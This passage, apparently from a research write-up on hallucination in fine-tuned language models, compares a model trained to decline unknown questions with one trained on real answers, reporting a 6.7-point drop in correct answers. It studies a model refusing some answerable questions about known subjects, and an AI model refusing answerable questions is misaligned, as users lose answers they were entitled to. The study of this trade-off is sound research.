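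The relabelling prevented far more wrong answers than right ones. Still, at early stopping, the model's share of right answers was 6.7 points lower than that of the model trained on the real answers. Longer training lowered it by another 1.9 points, although the 61.8% figure stayed constant. The model may have refused some questions about known subjects because their names resembled those of unknown ones, as interference would predict.

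This result, the directions in Gemma 2, and Kang and colleagues' experiments on unfamiliar questions suggest that pretrained models contain a rough signal of which facts they have learned. Whether they use it depends on the fine-tuning data. The model trained on real answers started from the same pretrained weights but gave an answer to every test question.
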